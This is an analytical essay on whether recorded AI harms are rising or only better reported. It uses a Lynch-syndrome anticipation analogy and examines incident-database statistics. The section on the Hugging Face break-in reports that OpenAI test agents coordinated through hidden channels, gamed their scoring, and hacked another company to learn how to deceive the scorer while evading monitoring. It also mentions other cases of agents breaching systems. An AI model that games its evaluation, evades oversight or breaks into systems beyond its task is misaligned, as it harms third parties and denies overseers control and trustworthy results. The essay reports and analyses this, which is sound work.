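Here γ is the change in age from one generation to the next, so a negative value means anticipation. Like survival analysis, the model can include data from carriers who are still healthy. The choice of method makes a large difference to the estimate. Studies of affected parents and children with Lynch syndrome, including one by Nilbert and colleagues in 2009, had mostly estimated the gap at 5.5 to 10 years. In 2010, Philip Boonstra and colleagues reviewed the available methods, applied a model of this kind to Danish families, and got 3.3 years.

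The model can only use healthy carriers who are in the data. Litton and colleagues applied a version of it to their BRCA families, but every woman in the younger generation already had cancer.

### Change between generations or between birth years

The Swedish study included 1,003 carriers from 239 families, and 719 of the carriers had had cancer. Von Salomé and colleagues estimated that the age at diagnosis fell by 2.1 years per generation (confidence interval 1.0 to 3.2). For *PMS2*, the gene with the lowest cancer risk of the four, they estimated a fall of 7.3 years, but this came from only 14 families and the interval was wide (1.5 to 13.2).

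Lost fertility was unlikely to explain the gap. Stupart and colleagues had shown in a simulation that early cancer could create a false gap of 1.8 years by preventing people from having children, mainly those who fell ill before 29. But in Sweden over 96 per cent of carriers were still free of cancer at 29.

The researchers did not include year of birth in their main model. Children are born after their parents, so anything that makes people born later develop cancer younger, or have it found younger, will look like anticipation. This birth-cohort effect can come from a real change in the disease, for example through diet, or from a change in detection. Either way, it would affect people born in the same year alike, whichever generation of the family they belong to.

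Two families show how the explanations can be separated. Suppose either that each generation falls ill five years younger than the last, or that people born 25 years later fall ill five years younger:

| Person | Year of birth | Onset if generation matters | Onset if year of birth matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, family A | 1910 | 60 | 60 |
| Child, family A | 1935 | 55 | 55 |
| Parent, family B | 1935 | 60 | 55 |
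| Child, family B | 1960 | 55 | 50 |

Within each family the gap is five years under both explanations. Only a comparison of the two people born in 1935, the child in family A and the parent in family B, distinguishes the explanations. The parent falls ill at a later age than the child if generation matters, but at the same age if year of birth matters. Researchers therefore need people from different generations who were born at about the same time, and must allow for the possibility that one family tends to develop cancer later than another.

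Ten Broeke and colleagues made this comparison for *PMS2*, using 152 European families. They left out the index patients and everyone born after 1950, so that everyone left had had at least 65 years in which to fall ill. They weighted untested relatives by their chance of carrying the mutation, which was one half for the brother or child of a known carrier. The analysis included 637 people, 123 of whom had had bowel cancer.

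Before adjustment for year of birth, the second generation's risk of bowel cancer at a given age was 2.24 times the first generation's, and the third's was 2.64 times the first's. After adjustment for year of birth and sex, these ratios fell to 1.30 and 1.07, and neither was significant. Risk rose by about 5 per cent for each later year of birth. *PMS2-associated Lynch syndrome* (ten Broeke, 2018) gives median birth years of 1912 and 1927 for the first two generations. Growth of 5 per cent a year over those 15 years gives a factor of 2.1, close to the original ratio of 2.24. The same calculation gives 4.5 for the third generation, well above the observed 2.64, so the yearly figure is only a rough guide.

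The researchers concluded that birth cohort was the most likely explanation. Jenny von Salomé, who led the Swedish study, was a co-author. They also cited Guindalini and colleagues, who found a similar birth cohort effect in BRCA families in 2016.

This is good evidence that the original estimate for *PMS2* was too high, but it does not show that anticipation is absent. The adjusted ratio for the second generation could lie anywhere between 0.65 and 2.62, a range that includes the Swedish estimate of 1.86. Because generation and year of birth rise together, adjusting for year of birth leaves little information about the effect of generation, and can remove a real effect along with a false one.

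In 2011, Boonstra and colleagues tried to get around this by estimating how the age at diagnosis had changed among all patients in a bowel cancer registry, most of whom had no Lynch mutation, and subtracting that trend from the Danish family data. This should remove the effect of general changes in diet or diagnosis and leave any anticipation, which should appear only within affected families. They still found gaps of 2.8 years for *MLH1*, 2.5 for *MSH2* and 1.0 for *MSH6*. The same correction reduced the overall estimate for the Swedish data from 2.1 years to 1.4.

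However, correcting for a trend in the general population cannot remove a bias that operates only in affected families. Relatives of Lynch patients receive genetic tests and regular bowel examinations that most people do not, and the remaining gap of one to three years is small enough that lead time could explain it.

The proposed mechanisms do not settle the matter either. Von Salomé and colleagues suggest that carriers repair DNA slightly less well, so errors build up in their eggs and sperm and pass to their children. They point to mouse eggs lacking *PMS2*, which develop into embryos with more mutations. Ten Broeke and colleagues reply that a carrier still has one working copy of the gene, and that repair fails only in cells that lose that copy as well.

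Ten Broeke and colleagues do accept anticipation in Li-Fraumeni syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes many kinds of cancer, because birth cohort does not explain it there. One suggestion is that children of late-onset carriers inherit additional risk variants from the other parent. Penrose's genetic model for myotonic dystrophy was similar and had the same limit. Such variants make the age of onset vary more, but they would lower it steadily only if they built up over the generations.

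## The case that AI is doing more harm

Doctors who examined patients with myotonic dystrophy kept reporting anticipation after geneticists rejected it, and they turned out to be right. Some people who work most closely with AI incident reports also believe the growing harm they see is real. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Daniel Atherton, the AIID editor who writes its roundups: "AI is already causing real world harm." Atherton accepts that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise in incidents. But his roundups describe fraud and sexual abuse that are spreading and becoming more organised.

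### Harm that never reaches a database

Atherton points out that journalists cover only some incidents, and that people submit only some of that coverage to the AIID. He calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones.

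Atherton showed how much an editor can find by looking. In 2026 he came across reports of AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election, so he searched the local press, working back to earlier incidents. At least 15 of the 148 records that the AIID added between May and July concern Kosovo, and six of those describe events in 2025. Media outside Kosovo had paid such incidents little or no attention. The same search in other small countries would probably turn up more.

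A single record can also cover many victims. In his February 2026 roundup, Atherton lists one record for deepfake adverts that reportedly took 500 million kronor from 5,000 Swedish investors, and another for sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico. By one estimate cited by Booth, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. The AIID filed Grok's images of adults and minors under one incident number. If AI lets one operation reach more people, harm can grow faster than the number of records.

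Undercounting does not by itself show that harm is rising. The newborn screening in New York found far more carriers of the myotonic dystrophy mutation than expected, but it could not show whether the disease was starting earlier. The AIID understates the growth of harm only if the share of harm it misses has increased.

The share of incidents that the database misses may have grown. Atherton warns against letting existing harms become "part of the background noise", and a newspaper that has covered twenty fake Elon Musk adverts may well ignore the next one. Atherton's search in Kosovo, however, reduced the share that the database missed.

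Undercounting also makes it harder to treat the counts as a measure of harm, because the more incidents the AIID misses, the more its counts could grow through better reporting alone. If it records 80 per cent of one kind of incident, better reporting can raise that count by a quarter at most, but if it records 5 per cent, the count could rise twentyfold with no increase in harm.

### Harms that were rare before 2023

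Booth reports that before 2023, the systems that appeared most often in the AIID included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Deepfake video has since outnumbered all three combined. Incidents of malicious AI use, mainly for scams and disinformation, have increased eightfold since 2022. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker's results, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

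Reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of people harmed by their conversations with chatbots rose. If journalists had become more alert to AI failures of every kind, all the categories should have grown. But journalists also change subjects, and a reporter who starts covering chatbot delusions may have less time to cover biased hiring software.

A better argument is that some harms could not have occurred in earlier years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it could not have encouraged anyone's delusions in 2019, however closely reporters were watching. This reverses the logic of a negative control. Pearson found a trend where the supposed cause could not operate, but here there were no incidents before the cause existed. Total harm from ChatGPT must therefore have risen from zero. This does not show whether the average conversation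 has become more dangerous, or whether total harm was still rising in 2025.

The argument is weaker for fraud, because criminals ran fake investment schemes long before AI. A fraudster who once used a celebrity's photograph in an advert may now use a deepfake video, which adds an incident to the AIID even if the victim would have lost the money anyway. The database's causal test should exclude such cases, but an editor working from one news story can rarely identify them.

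Atherton answers that AI has changed how the fraud works. He describes criminals who produce fake endorsements cheaply, adjust them based on what attracts clicks, and use social media companies' advertising systems to find victims. "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model," he wrote in February 2026. Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. The study was Atherton's blog post, which listed examples from many countries but did not measure how common the fraud was.

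### A break in the deepfake count

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested whether deepfake incidents had risen more than publicity and the spread of tools could explain. They analysed 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured publicity by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". Because nobody knows how many deepfakes are made, they estimated the supply of tools from the stars that users had given eight projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

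Their statistical model then gave the number of incidents to expect in each month:

**expected incidents = tool availability × effect of search interest × smooth trend over time**

Abraham and colleagues compared the recorded number of incidents with the expected number and used an algorithm to find when the gap shifted. Recorded incidents were, on average, below the expected level until March 2022, then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean for the remaining 43 months. The researchers concluded that deepfake risk had moved irreversibly to a higher level.

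They linked the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but the tools came out 14 and 17 months after it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub project to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion to 17 August 2023. In the paper's appendix, they credit Roop with a "viral explosion" in 2023. Another of the eight projects, faceswap, had been public since December 2017, according to RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap*.

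The date of the break is also uncertain. It moved to February 2022 when the researchers tested other rates at which stars lose their weight, and to September 2021 when they repeated the test with the original 24 months. The date depends on few incidents, since the paper's monthly averages imply only about 14 in the five years before March 2022.

One setting controls how readily the algorithm adds another break. When this was made more permissive, the algorithm divided the same data into five periods. In the table, the adjusted level is the gap between recorded and expected incidents, measured in standard deviations from the gap's long-run mean.

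| Period | Incidents per month | Adjusted level |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

Here the jump comes in January 2023, and by 2025 the adjusted level is back near the mean, even though incidents were most frequent that year. So whether the rise looks permanent depends on how many breaks the analyst allows. Abraham and colleagues consider their main conclusion unchanged, but they leave open whether the risk fell in 2025 or the number of stars merely grew faster than the number of incidents.

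The smooth trend in the model makes both versions hard to interpret. The researchers estimated it from the same incidents, so it absorbs some of the increase they were looking for. An adjusted level near zero in 2025 means that incidents matched a rising curve, not that they had returned to their 2017 level. A smooth curve also tends to run above the count just before a sudden jump and below it just after, so the adjusted counts would show a quiet period followed by a break, whatever caused the jump.

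GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure, because a star is a bookmark and people can star software without running it. Deep-Live-Cam, another of the eight projects, reached the top of GitHub's trending list in August 2024, according to Star History's *hacksider/Deep-Live-Cam*, and stars probably reflect that kind of publicity as well as use. The measure also leaves out commercial apps and chatbots such as Grok, which scammers and school pupils can use without visiting GitHub. If people took up those products faster than they starred the eight projects, wider use would show up in the model as greater risk.

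Google searches reflect the public's curiosity rather than how hard the AI Incident Database's contributors look for incidents, so they are not a good measure of reporting probability either. An increase of one standard deviation in searches went with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the margin of error runs from about 0.85 to 4.2 times. People also search for "deepfake" because a deepfake has just hurt someone. Adjusting for searches could therefore remove part of a real rise, as adjusting for year of birth could in families with Lynch syndrome.

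Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate a rise in deepfake harm from contributors' extra vigilance during the 2023 boom in generative AI. They also found that, in the one case they could check, the AIID's record of self-driving incidents did not match the pattern in official collision reports.

The AIID's unadjusted count of deepfake incidents rose roughly 28-fold, from about 0.23 a month before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards. If the amount of harm had stayed the same, the database could have recorded no more than one incident in 28 in the earlier period. That is possible, given how much Atherton thinks it misses, but the tools became so much better and easier to use over these years that it is hard to believe harm did not rise as well.

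### Counts of severe incidents

A count of severe incidents should depend less on how hard people look, because reporters will seldom overlook a robotaxi that kills a pedestrian, even if they miss a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. If they already cover 90 per cent of such deaths, looking harder can raise the count by only 11 per cent. If the count doubled, most of the increase would have to come from more deaths.

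This reasoning fails if people notice the harm but not the part AI played in it. The mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 made national news immediately, but the AIID didn't add a record of ChatGPT's alleged role in planning it until more than a year later. If police and lawyers start to check chatbot histories routinely, they will link more deaths to AI even if AI contributes to no more deaths than before.

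A count of severe incidents would also leave out most of the small losses that build up into serious harm. Simon Mylius, who developed the MIT tracker, told Booth that disinformation and the erosion of privacy are less obvious in any single incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

The tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of the AIID's reports on a scale taken from an existing taxonomy of AI harm (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The number of incidents that caused at least moderate harm of more than one type, such as physical injury and damage to property, has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *High Severity Multiple Categories*). Booth puts the growth of the whole database at about 50 per cent a year in that period, so their number seems to have grown faster than that of other incidents.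 But the group includes moderate harm, which reporters can easily miss, so increased reporting may still explain much of its growth.

Two other measures also suggest that AI is doing more harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* shows that the model has rated fewer incidents of toxic and malicious content as negligible in each of the past seven years. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the share of incidents classed as "unacceptable" risk, the most serious class under the EU AI Act, has risen every year since 2022 and reached 4 per cent in 2025.

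All these trends depend on the model's judgement. In the pilot study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, several models agreed with the two experts' joint severity ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That is a low bar, since the experts' agreement was only 0.31. The models did worst on the EU risk classes, where four of the eight scored below chance. Clearer instructions brought the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, up to the experts' level, but Opus 4.6 had proposed the changes after reading the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents.

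If the model makes random mistakes at the same rate every year, they cannot cause the share of severe incidents to rise, but they can inflate the number as the database grows. For example, if the model wrongly put 3 in every 100 ordinary incidents in the "unacceptable" class, the number in that class would rise with the total, and most of the 4 per cent in 2025 would be mistakes. The share could rise falsely if news reports changed, because the model may rate similar events higher when the articles are longer and give more detail about injuries and losses.

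### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called the attack unprecedented. People who think AI is becoming more harmful can cite it as a new kind of event that better record-keeping does not explain.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because of design mistakes. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some discovered they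 could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the proof without completing the task. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, although METR understands that OpenAI never set up such a check. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could deceive it. These figures are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and its data did not include all the activity.

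Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack on Hugging Face "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The attack was hard to detect. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how OpenAI's monitoring missed it. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was involved or who was running it, according to Elcomsoft, a forensic software company. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

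The activity leading up to the attack began in May. A smaller company might never have noticed the intruder, or might have assumed it was a person. So even an attack this large can go unrecorded if nobody is watching closely enough, and earlier ones may have gone unrecorded too.

One event is enough to prove that AI agents can cooperate, against their developer's intentions, to break into another company's systems, but it is poor evidence that the rate of such break-ins has changed. If they were equally likely in 2025 and 2026, and only one occurred in the two years, there was a 50% chance that it would happen in 2026. A single event in a year is also compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

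Evidence from outside the incident record could show more than the record does. If tests established that earlier models could not carry out such an attack, the risk must have risen from zero, just as the risk of harm from ChatGPT was zero before ChatGPT existed.

The attack is also weak evidence about the AI products that most people use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The agents ran without the usual safeguards, and some could reason for far longer than the models available to OpenAI's customers. But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released to the public.

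The break-in was recorded as Incident 1604 and added only one to the total. The AI Incident Database also lists a similar case, dated 30 July 2026, in which one of Anthropic's research models scanned about 9,000 internet targets during a test and reportedly broke into a real company's application. Two such events within weeks are better evidence of a trend than one, unless the first prompted companies to search their own records.

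## The case that more reporting explains the rise

By 16 October 2026, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A count based on publication dates would place such cases months too late. Comparing them with 2025 would also require knowing whether OpenAI had searched that year's records as thoroughly.

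There is good evidence that editors and companies have been finding and publishing a larger share of the harm, but it is harder to establish how much of the rise this explains.

### From the event to the record

Suppose police arrest a woman because facial recognition software wrongly matched her face to a thief's. She notices the harm at once, but she may think it was an ordinary police mistake unless someone tells her that software identified her. The search must also leave a trace in a police file or court document, and a lawyer or reporter must find it and make it public. Then a contributor must find the article and submit it to the AIID, and an editor must agree that the case fits the rules. Passing all six stages of Mengesha and colleagues' funnel can take years. Between May and July 2026, the editors added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

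Over time, more events can get through each stage. Companies that monitor their AI agents notice misbehaviour they would once have missed. Chatbot conversations leave transcripts that police and lawyers can obtain long afterwards. People also learn to suspect AI. A mother who heard her daughter's voice in a fake kidnapping call in 2018 might have thought the caller was a good mimic, but today the police would probably suggest a voice clone. Such suspicions will sometimes be wrong. Many AIID titles describe a voice or video only as "purportedly" AI-generated, and some of these cases may involve no AI.

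The database's contributors also have better tools. Mengesha and colleagues found that some of them set up keyword alerts or use language models and Google Translate to follow the press in other languages.

The AIID could grow substantially just by recording more of what newspapers have already covered. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID's records with those of the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, which, like the AIID, has human editors. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. The two edited databases could therefore triple their combined total without any new harm occurring. Language models did much of the sorting, so some of the 6,129 may be hidden duplicates or fall outside the AIID's rules, but the gap is too wide for such cases to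 explain all of it.

Mengesha and colleagues show how coverage can inflate the count in one category. They looked for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. A language model matched eight entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles that described no single event, the researchers had one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

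The AIID's matches rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Both 2024 matches were individual suicides, but only six of the 2025 matches concerned individual people. Three others reported safety tests in which someone got a chatbot to give harmful answers, and three were broader accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Half the 2025 entries therefore existed because people had looked for the problem. If we count only individual cases, both databases show a threefold rise, whereas the raw matches rose sixfold in the AIID and nearly tenfold in the other database. The remaining rise may be real, but it is based on only a handful of people.

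### Editors who go looking

The AIID's capacity to take in reports changed in late 2024, which complicates comparisons between 2024 and 2025. In the roundup for December 2024 and January 2025, Atherton wrote that the editors had worked through much of their initial backlog around November 2024 and could then more easily keep up with incidents as the news broke.

The backlog must have included many events from 2024, so clearing it would have raised that year's total too. But the editors could follow 2025's incidents from the start. They probably missed some of 2024's because the news had moved on before they had time to look.

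Later batches also suggest that the editors can add only as many records as they have time for. They created 101 records from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months and 109 in the three after that. A small team working at capacity would produce such steady numbers, though harm may also have been steady over those nine months. The next batch had 148 records. Atherton says it included several deliberate collections, among them self-driving incidents and chatbot harms that the press had reported earlier, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

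The same batch includes incidents Atherton found by searching Kosovo's local press. One editor's search in a country of fewer than two million people thus raised the total for 2025 after the AI Index had published it. Atherton worked backwards through the coverage, but none of the incidents from Kosovo is dated before late August 2025. Fake political videos may have been new to Kosovo that summer, older ones may have left fewer traces, or the search may not have gone back any further.

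Searches like this can also make the curve less steep. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. The results included a Croatian case from 2023 that used the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić, and at least six Croatian and Bulgarian cases from 2024, mostly fake promotions for medical products. Adding them raised the totals for 2023 and 2024, which reduced the apparent growth since then. The effect on the trend depends on how far back the editors look, and they have no fixed rule for that.

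A few people submit most of the reports in the AIID. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. Most submitters had sent in a single report, while a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. One person had often supplied many of the articles on an incident. One such submitter said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

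Richards and colleagues therefore declined to use the number of reports per incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, to measure press interest. Their finding is about reports per incident, but an editor's interests can also affect the number of incidents. They found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suggested that the cluster might reflect the small team of editors who had submitted many of the reports.

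Editors can also influence what journalists look for. The *Guardian* called Atherton's February 2026 blog post on deepfake fraud a "study", and other outlets repeated the description. A week after the post, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) attributed the finding to "a study by the AI Incident Database". The post had drawn its examples from news reports, so newspapers were presenting their own earlier coverage as new evidence. If such articles prompt reporters to look for more deepfake scams, the next roundup will contain more of them.

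Nobody has measured how large this loop is. Scams were again the largest group in the next roundup, with 22 of 109 records, but they had been the largest group before the *Guardian* wrote about them. Atherton acknowledged that the database takes in many deepfake scams because the press covers them heavily.

### A comparison with California's collision reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the AIID against a record that does not depend on news interest. Any company that tests them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports.

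If the AIID tracked the same danger, months with many collisions should also have had many AIID incidents. The correlation was only 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). News can lag behind a crash, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at two months, was only 0.199, and no shift produced a significant correlation.

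They then sorted the months in each series into six phases, which run from no recorded incidents, through rapid growth, to harm that is rare and under control. The two series agreed on the phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would give 9.7 per cent. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this as a fraction of the possible improvement on chance:

**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

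A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The exact values may need correcting, because the paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74.

An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes found five in the collision reports and three in the AIID. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The AIID showed no abrupt change in early 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing.

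The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its series also included Teslas under human supervision and some crashes outside California. It had no incidents in more than half the months, and counts that small are noisy. Even if editors had picked a few collisions at random, their monthly totals would have correlated only weakly with those of the full list.

A weak correlation also cannot show whether the AIID exaggerated or understated the growth in collisions. But changes in the database's counts matched changes in collisions poorly, even though the industry has only a few companies and journalists watch it closely. There is no official record of deepfakes that could reveal a similar mismatch.

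### New disclosures and new laws

When a company or government opens a new channel for reports, the count can jump on that date even if the amount of harm hasn't changed. Companies' own figures also depend on how hard they look for violations. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) collected data from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts, moderation and reports of child sexual abuse material. They note that a company that spends more on detection will find more violations, and that the figures mix harm that occurred with harm the company prevented.

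A single policy change can account for most of the moderation measures a company reports. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the existing links. Those removals made up over 80 per cent of the moderation measures the company took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues left them out because they reflected one decision by OpenAI rather than a wave of misuse. Anthropic sent no reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in 2023, so its figures can only rise from there.

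Company disclosures probably explain little of the AIID's growth up to 2025, because companies rarely report their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. OpenAI's 19 cases show how quickly this could change for particular kinds of harm, such as agents misbehaving inside a laboratory, which outsiders may be unable to discover unless the company discloses them.

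Several laws now require reports on AI incidents, but they do not require anyone to publish them. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the duties as follows:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Duty to publish the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | None |
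| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | None |

The European reports go to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, depending on the system, and nobody is required to combine them. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

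Given their dates, these laws are unlikely to have caused the rise so far. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report, while New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In Europe, an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If a government later publishes the reports it has received, or a journalist obtains them, the AIID may gain many incidents at once.

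Securities regulation shows how new guidance can change what a record indicates. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American companies' warnings to investors about cyberattacks. At first, companies that gave such warnings were more likely to suffer a breach later. After the regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link weakened. Warnings about AI have since spread even faster. In 2023, 12 per cent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their annual reports, and by 2025 the figure was 72 per cent. The danger to those companies is unlikely to have grown sixfold in two years.

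### Software flaws and the search for them

Software vulnerabilities are flaws that an attacker could use to break into a program. Security organisations had recorded more than 100,000 of them in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Defenders now use AI to search code for weaknesses, much as doctors scan the relatives of cancer patients and find tumours before anyone notices a lump. Many of the flaws must have been in the software for years.

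The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent while the number of recorded flaws doubled, from about 50,000 in 2025 to about 100,000 in 2026. The number of exploited flaws therefore roughly doubled as well, from about 700 to 1,400. If better searching were the whole explanation, attackers would have exploited about as many flaws as before, and the exploited share would have halved. The number of exploited flaws may grow further, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded ones.

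AI may be helping attackers as well as defenders. The search for flaws may also cause some attacks, since criminals can learn of a published flaw and use it before everyone has installed the repair. Reporting and harm would then rise together. Part of the increase in exploited flaws could still come from better detection, because security firms can list a flaw as exploited only after they notice an attack. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the damage, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

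### When harm stops being news

Trout and colleagues expect public interest in AI to bring more incidents into the AIID, but they also expect individual failures to get less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect the loss of coverage is by far the larger effect but have not measured it.

Suppose pupils at 100 schools make fake nude images of their classmates in one year, and newspapers report 40 of the cases. Three years later it happens at 400 schools, but editors have grown used to the story and report only one case in ten. The database would again show 40 incidents, although the harm had quadrupled. Mengesha and colleagues give non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example of a harm that may now be common enough to need population surveys instead of incident reports.

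Sometimes, though, journalists stay interested in incidents that repeat. When Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, Richards and colleagues found that reporters began counting the crashes and blaming the company rather than the driver. The AIID also still records familiar scams. In the three months to January 2026, its editors added at least five records of schemes that used Elon Musk's name or likeness, including one about a Florida couple who reportedly lost $45,000.

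Fatigue is therefore likely to affect some harms more than others. Editors can add to this effect by grouping similar events under one title. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AIID sometimes does this when the press treats closely related events as a single story.

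## The case that more use explains the rise

Even if reporters and editors caught the same share of AI harm every year, incident counts would rise as more people used AI. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of about 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If each user had faced the same small risk of harm throughout, total harm would have grown about sixfold.

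On this account, more people are being harmed because people use AI more, not because anyone is watching more closely or the technology has become worse. Similarly, a country that doubles its number of drivers will have more road deaths even if every journey is as safe as before.

Those deaths still matter, even if the rate per conversation is lower. A lower rate does not help parents whose son died after confiding in a chatbot, and a crisis line still has to answer every call. Knowing the cause of the rise mainly helps regulators choose a remedy. If harm per use is growing, they should look for a fault in the product, but if use is growing, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that limits on deployment or access may work better.

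### Four possible trajectories

To tell these cases apart, Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods and ask whether exposure and harm per use rose or fell:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

If they cannot estimate one of the trends, or if it changes by less than about 5 per cent, they call the case unclassifiable.

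The labels show only the direction of the two trends, so total harm can still grow in a "mitigating" case. Harm could be "concentrating" if a companion app loses most of its users but keeps the most dependent ones, who then fare worse.

### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied this scheme to conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found no complete data on how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them, so they estimated it from partial sources.

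They multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide by 18 per cent, the share who live in the United States. They then divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to include users of other chatbots. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, about 34 million people. By December 2025 the estimate was 243 million.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every week and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiplied each month's conversations by the share of responses that OpenAI would consider undesired, which gave about 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

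Exposure therefore tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7. The rate fell from 60 per cent (2.4 ÷ 4) to 33 per cent (4 ÷ 12), which makes the case "mitigating". Each input has a weakness:

| Input | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million, rising to 850 million | The researchers filled in missing months by assuming steady growth |
| Share of users in the US | 18% | They used one figure for both years |
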